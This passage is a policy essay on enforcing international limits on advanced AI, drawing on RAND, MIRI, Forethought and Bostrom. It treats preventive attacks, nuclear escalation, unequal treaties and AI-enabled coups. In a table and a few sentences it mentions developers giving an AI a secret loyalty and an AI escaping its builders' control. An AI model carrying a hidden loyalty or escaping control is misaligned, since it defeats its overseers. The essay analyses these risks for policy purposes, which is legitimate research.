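In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant describes a Hoover Institution war game in which political staffers and China specialists played Chinese leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. In the game, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the players learned that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance and sending troops. These events were scripted, so they are evidence of what the game's designers found plausible, and much weaker evidence of what real leaders would do.

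### Damage to nuclear systems

Nuclear forces depend on radars, satellites and communication lines to tell a real attack from a false alarm, and some of these use the same power and networks as civilians. An operation meant to cut the power to a data centre might also disable a radar, and officers would then have to consider whether someone was preparing a nuclear strike.

Similar damage has occurred without disaster. In October 2010 an equipment fault cut off the US Air Force's contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. It happened at a quiet time, and nobody mistook it for an attack. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the attacks were the start of a nuclear war. Russia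 would be much more alarmed if an American operation caused the same damage.

*Against racing to AGI* describes three other ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

- Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or knock out command centres before anyone could respond.
- AI could help intelligence agencies find submarines and mobile missiles. Governments that feared losing their deterrent would put their forces on higher alert and react to weaker signs of an attack.
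- Faster, AI-assisted decisions would leave less time to correct mistakes or call a rival on a hotline, though a well-designed system might also give leaders better advice.

All three are conjecture. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that no state could realistically test a disarming strike, which is a good reason to doubt that the second would succeed. His argument is less reassuring about alert levels, since a government may raise them just because it believes its weapons are at risk.

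### How likely a preventive attack is

The most thorough assessment of the overall danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They consider how AGI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks would affect international politics. They examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement.

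The study's framework has four variables, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430*. One is the expected shift in the balance of power. A state that falls behind can hope to catch up if advanced AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, but if AI improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly, the state may expect a permanent disadvantage and have more reason to attack.

Another variable is how well an attack would work. The largest data centres are easy to find, but an attacker may miss a copied model or chips at a secret site. The consequences for the attacker matter too. Hacking might bring it little harm, while firing missiles at a nuclear-armed state could provoke retaliation that destroys several of its cities.

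The last variable is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash include in this the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, even if it never attacks. An enforcer can easily create that fear because enforcement requires making demands.

A rough formula shows how the variables combine. Let L be what a state would lose under a rival's domination, π the chance of such domination if the state waits, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and K the expected cost of attacking. The state attacks if

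s·π·L > K

The following values are invented, with L = 100 and K = 20.

| What leaders believe | s | π | s·π·L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters, but slowly, and attacks do little | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | Wait |
| AI will be decisive, but attacks do little | 0.25 | 0.7 | 17.5 | Wait |
| AI will be decisive, and attacks work fairly well | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35 | Attack |

In this example, no single belief is enough, which fits the study's account of when leaders might use force. They would have to expect a decisive and irreversible loss of power to a deadly enemy, and also believe that force could prevent it without starting a general war. They are most likely to use force if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if the changes are rapid and the first state to develop AGI keeps its lead.

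Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI can see how valuable it is and may be confident of winning, while a state without it would be attacking a strong opponent on the basis of a forecast. The finding is a problem for the plan to build up superior power first and impose limits afterwards, because the state carrying out that plan would be trying to preserve a monopoly and might have the means to attack anyone who threatened it.

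Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more pessimistic, predicting sabotage and also warning that destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of great-power conflict. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because states could sabotage one another often and still rarely go to war. But MAIM also depends on the threat of harsher measures when hacking fails. Those threats are not very credible if Burdette and Demelash are right that leaders will nearly always shrink from war, and more credible but also more dangerous if they are wrong.

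According to the summary of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make the pressure to act early especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack a rival that is building it. People who want a limit on AI cannot avoid this risk, because they have to convince governments that superintelligence is dangerous. But what they emphasise could affect how leaders respond. A leader who expects the winner to rule the world has a reason both to race and to attack. One who expects everyone to lose control has less reason to race and may prefer an agreement, but might still attack a rival that refused.

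### Compared with an open race

Abandoning enforcement would not remove the risk of war. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which players represent governments and technology firms. Its developers reported that governments in the game sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that this concern has grown over time. The game probably makes force look too attractive, because players do not live with the consequences of a war. Still, it suggests that a race can lead to preventive attacks even when there is no treaty to enforce.

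Formal models support the same conclusion, but Root's model and RAND's prisoner's dilemma model both assume a dangerous race from the start, so they cannot show that coercion would be safer.

Advocates of racing to AGI see a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they think this overstates the benefits of racing. The leader may need to be many steps ahead to dominate anyone, and a rival can steal its model or attack before it gets that far. Racing also makes war and loss of control more likely. They revise the payoffs as follows.

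| | Advocates' view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Only the order of these numbers matters. In the revised version, a country gains nothing by racing alone, so both can hold back. But racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would race. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

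Let q₁ be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and q₀ the chance that the rival races if the country holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2q₁ to the country and holding back is worth 3 − 3q₀, so holding back is better if q₀ is less than two-thirds of q₁. If q₁ is 0.9, so that the rival would almost certainly race in response, the country should hold back as long as q₀ is below 0.6.

Threats of sabotage or sanctions could reduce q₀. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such deterrence worth studying but worry that it could lead to nuclear war. They think a race would also pose this risk, and say they cannot determine which is more dangerous.

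Their caution is reasonable, partly because "coercion" covers very different policies. In the invented figures below, the chance that an attack grows into a great-power war is fixed at 40 per cent.

| Policy | Chance of a confrontation | Chance that someone then attacks | Chance of great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 per cent |
| Limit that the great powers accept | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 per cent |
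| Ultimatum from one great power to another | 0.6 | 0.6 | 14.4 per cent |

An enforcer is more likely than an ordinary competitor to attack in a confrontation, because it has promised to. Coercion is still safer than a race if it makes confrontations rare enough. A limit that both the United States and China accepted could make them rare enough, because the likely violators would be weaker states with few chips. An ultimatum from one of them to the other probably would not, because it would start a confrontation that a race might have avoided, and past attempts to change states' behavior by threat give little reason to expect a great power to yield.

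The total risk of war also depends on how long the danger lasts. A four-year race with a 5 per cent annual risk of war would carry a total risk of about 19 per cent. A standoff with a 1 per cent annual risk would reach that level in about 20 years. Enforcement by threat therefore looks better as a temporary measure, to allow time for inspections or safety research, than as a permanent arrangement. The danger of a race might also continue after it ended, if the winner had to defend its monopoly.

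### Making attacks futile

The two RAND plans, Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout, try to make war less likely without enforcing a limit. Mazarr accepts that a promise not to attack would not be enough, because the United States and China trust each other too little, but he sees it as a basis for other steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also restrain its use of its new capabilities so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them.

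Much of the plan concerns what happens if restraint fails. The United States would protect its power grid and other essential services, practise working through disruptions and improve its ability to identify attackers. It would keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

The plan's main difficulty is that it asks each country to learn as much as possible about its rival's AI while hiding and dispersing its own. If both succeed in hiding, neither will know much about the other, and each may assume the worst. The plan also relies on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress. Early in 2026 he predicted a series of separate dangers, possibly within months, including AI models that cause harm spontaneously. The attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction well, but Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development is less consistent with gradual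 progress.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, puts more weight on defence against new weapons. Besides resilience, they want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible. The strategy therefore depends less on a particular forecast than Mazarr's does. But a rival could easily mistake a programme to neutralise its newest weapons for an attempt to gain superiority, and the strategy would do little against an AI that escaped its builders' control.

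Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site, the chance of destroying every site is 33 per cent with five sites but only about 1 per cent with twenty. A government that knows this has less reason to strike first.

Building those sites would take years, and a rival that noticed might attack while it still could. Once finished, they would protect a forbidden project as well as a lawful one. A state can reduce this problem by hardening its data centres without hiding them and letting inspectors in. Inspections would reassure its rivals, and if they still misjudged what they saw, the data centres would be protected from attack. If the state later expelled the inspectors, others could still cut off its chip supply and impose sanctions, but they could no longer make the quick strike that both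 MAIM and MIRI's Article XII rely on as a last resort.

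## Who would hold the power to enforce

Every plan to enforce an AI limit gives somebody the means to inspect, sabotage or attack other people's computers. Whoever has those means could also use them to keep rival countries weak or to stay in power at home.

### Unequal rules between states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It allows nuclear weapons to the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspections. The five choose which of their own civilian plants inspectors may see. In return for the other members' commitments, the treaty lets them use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

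India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it and later built a bomb. Most countries joined anyway, partly because it kept their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons too. The promise to disarm has been much harder to enforce. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

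The same five countries are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, where each can veto a penalty against itself. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Baruch wanted to avoid this problem by abolishing the veto for atomic violations.

MIRI's draft agreement is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, because its training limits would bind the United States and China too. But only those two countries would have a vote on the Executive Council at first, and about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. Countries such as India and France would have to accept limits on training and research without a vote on changing them. American and Chinese officials could interview these countries' AI researchers and work as auditors inside their high-risk laboratories. Article X would also entitle the American and Chinese governments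 to everything the coalition's technical staff learned.

Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is realistic, since no agreement could work without these two countries, and that it could respond quickly. They leave open who might join later. They model the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can decide by majority vote. A country that rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory might well reject this agreement too, which would give the coalition another holdout to coerce.

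A freeze would also preserve much of the lead the United States had at the start. American companies would keep models trained with far more than 10^24 operations, and nobody else could legally train one on that scale. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, but it would still have many more chips for running today's AI than any other country. Other countries could narrow the gap by using published models.

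The other two plans are more unequal. Only countries that can sabotage a great power's AI projects can take part in MAIM. Under the plan to build up superior power first, the leader would write the rules alone.

### Power within the enforcing state

A government that enforces an AI limit will want to keep some of its work secret, and officials can use secrecy to hide their own misconduct. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed fines and prison sentences for revealing atomic secrets. In 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official told colleagues to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The public did not learn the full extent of the experiments until the 1990s.

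Under MIRI's draft, each member would have an agency to track researchers whose work came close to the forbidden topics and punish those who broke the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A government could watch a group that small without watching everyone else. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the technology.

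How many people a government would have to monitor depends on whether the research ban works. If training became three times as efficient each year, after four years a fifth of an H100, roughly the computing power of an expensive gaming PC, could do what 16 H100s do today. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so. They want researchers monitored now to avoid the need to monitor the whole population later.

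Even limited monitoring could frighten people for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the draft would let Chinese officials interview a Chinese citizen who works on machine learning in California and has criticised Beijing online. An American official could be in the room, but that would do little to reassure her if her parents lived in China.

Control of AI itself could be more dangerous than surveillance. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup now needs many helpers, who may refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If each helper has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, a plot that needs 100 helpers has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting them all, while one that needs five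 has a 77 per cent chance. These figures are only a rough guide because real helpers influence one another, but replacing people with AI could make a coup much easier by leaving fewer people who might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen, and enforcing an AI limit could make each of them less or more likely.

| Route to a coup | How enforcement could close it | How enforcement could open it |
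|---|---|---|
| Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them | The limit keeps AI from becoming capable enough | The enforcement agency automates its own work, leaving fewer people to refuse an unlawful order |
| Developers give an AI a secret loyalty to themselves, and others then come to rely on it | Outside inspectors examine the code and data before training | The government licenses so few suppliers that one hidden loyalty reaches most of its systems |
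| A few officials or executives have sole access to AI that is much better at hacking, planning or designing weapons | Nobody may build such AI, including the enforcer | The enforcer builds it in secret to stay ahead |

The plan to first build up superior power carries the greatest risk of a coup, because it requires one project to have far better AI than anyone else and to guard it closely. A president and a few officials might control a government project, and if the government relied on a company instead, the chief executive might have as much power as the president. A worldwide ban would largely remove this danger while it held, since nobody would have the AI needed for such a coup. MAIM would leave both great powers' projects running, so each country would still need protection against its own leaders.

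Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their best systems with several institutions. Enforcement creates pressure to concentrate AI instead, because a few large sites are easier to inspect than many small ones. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give members 120 days to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities, and inspectors could then ask them to use fewer sites. With the chips in declared facilities, a leader who wanted to seize the country's AI would know where to send troops.

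### Powers that outlast the danger

Enforcers also have reasons to extend their powers. Officials expect more blame for a disaster they failed to prevent than for a restriction nobody needed, and their budgets depend on the danger continuing. In 2001 the US Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on the same law to bomb Islamic State, which had by then broken with al-Qaeda.

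An AI agency would find it easy to extend its mandate because the forbidden activity is hard to define. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. But they don't want a narrow definition because it might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by methods it leaves out.

It would also be hard to agree that the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Under the council's rules, the United States and China would both have to approve lifting the limits, so either could keep them in place by refusing.

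The UN sanctions on Iraq had the same flaw. The Security Council imposed them in 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new vote that the United States or Britain could block, a power lawyers call a reverse veto. The sanctions stayed in force until after the 2003 invasion.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for strong global policing of dangerous technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

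Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sees three sources of vulnerability. States cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, so the threat of punishment would not stop them. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them.

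Bostrom argues that policing and global governance could together protect the world from most "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. The policing would have to stop nearly everyone who would use such a technology for mass destruction before they acted, and the governance would have to be strong enough to make every state comply. His most extreme example of policing is a "freedom tag", worn round the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A government could not build such a system in the few days after a dangerous discovery, which is a reason to build it early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism".

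He considers the hypothesis an open question. He does not recommend any of this or judge whether the benefits of such policing would outweigh the dangers. He also says that a single superpower would in theory be enough if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. This is close to the plan to build up superior power first.

The cheaper superintelligence is to build, the more his argument applies to it. As long as training takes thousands of chips, an enforcer has to control states and large companies, which it can do without making people wear cameras. If anyone could train a superintelligence at home, the case for watching everyone would be much stronger. For now, the hypothesis therefore supports inspecting data centres more than it supports mass surveillance.

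The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we may not have to assume technology will keep advancing. The point about motives is a fair reply to worries about a homemade bomb, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a company with good intentions might still lose control of it. If technology need not keep advancing, governments could limit the dangerous part, as MIRI proposes.

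The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that dictatorships have sometimes weakened because people could compare them with freer and richer countries, but that under a world government there would be no other countries to compare. Bostrom accepts that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. A global police force would also need someone to decide which technologies were too dangerous to allow, and whoever decided could ban any that threatened their own position.

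### Whether uncontrolled AI would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the current path is more dangerous. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and few institutions could stop them from keeping it permanently. A halt would give governments time to prepare. Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers they want are not new, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

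This answer is strongest for people who expect alignment to succeed. Suppose uncontrolled development has an 80 per cent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, and half of those cases leave a handful of people in charge. The chance of rule by a handful is then 40 per cent, so an enforcement regime with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny looks much safer. But MIRI thinks alignment is likely to fail. If alignment has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of rule by a handful falls to 5 per cent, and the regime is more likely to produce a tyranny than uncontrolled development is. The case for the agreement would then have to rest on preventing extinction, which is already MIRI's main argument for it.

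The answer also assumes that one group would get far ahead. If several companies and countries built superintelligence at about the same time, they might keep one another in check, though their rivalry could be dangerous too.

A dictatorship with a superintelligence on its side might last forever, while a treaty can collapse or lose its members. Most of the monitoring MIRI proposes would also track computer chips, which reveals much less about people's lives than watching people directly. The main exception is the monitoring of researchers.

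The halt would postpone the problem of concentrated power without solving it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Whoever controlled that project might be in the same position as the one to ten people they worry about now. They say governments could also require a solution to power concentration before lifting the limits, but they do not propose one.

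### Safeguards that have worked

To prevent governments from misusing their new powers, Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency. They give few details, but each has some precedent in arms control.

Shared control has worked best between countries that could inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so each side had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The United States and China could restrain each other this way, but that would not protect a third country whose interests both were willing to ignore. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems to operate only with the permission of several independent parties. For an AI agreement, some of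 those parties could come from countries with no frontier AI companies.

An inspection body will find it hard to keep to a narrow mandate if it depends on the spies of its strongest members. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. The inspection body was discredited, and its replacement employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. MIRI's draft would rely heavily on American and Chinese intelligence, so it would be open to the same abuse.

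The draft has strong protections for whistleblowers. It would cancel secrecy agreements that stopped them from reporting violations and require members to offer them asylum. But these protections cover only reports of violations or serious risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that the government was using AI inspections to spy on journalists might not be protected.

Outside review can establish the facts even if it cannot stop a powerful state. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. ElBaradei kept his job and won another term in 2005 despite American opposition. In 2002, however, the United States had persuaded the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss its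 head, José Bustani. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. MIRI's November draft would let its council recall the head of the technical body without giving a reason.

Voting rules affect whether a review can continue. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria's government, a Russian ally, for a sarin attack. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for such attacks. An AI agreement could likewise let a majority of all members order a review of an enforcer's actions, even if the enforcer objected.

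Expiry dates work when a power ends unless people vote to renew it. In 2000 the Security Council limited its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to 12 months, and the embargo lapsed in 2001, after the two countries had made peace. But a deadline does little if the people voting don't know how officials have used the power. The US Congress set expiry dates for some of the surveillance powers it granted after September 2001, then renewed them several times. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

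An expiry date on the AI limit can be dangerous. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. It would be safer to keep the limit in place and put the expiry date on the enforcement powers. MIRI's draft does this in one small respect. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

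The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to holding enforcers to the same rules as everyone else. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it required the most powerful members to destroy their own weapons under inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both years after the deadline. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the treaty organisation's council can stop it. But no member is known to have used this right, and a 1998 US law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

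A similar exemption could develop for military AI. The draft on the book's website would let inspectors treat clusters differently depending on how sensitive they are for national security. Armies may not accept inspections otherwise, but an enforcer would be most likely to hide forbidden AI in military data centres. Under the plan to build up superior power first, the enforcer could not accept inspections, because its power would depend on AI it forbade to everyone else.
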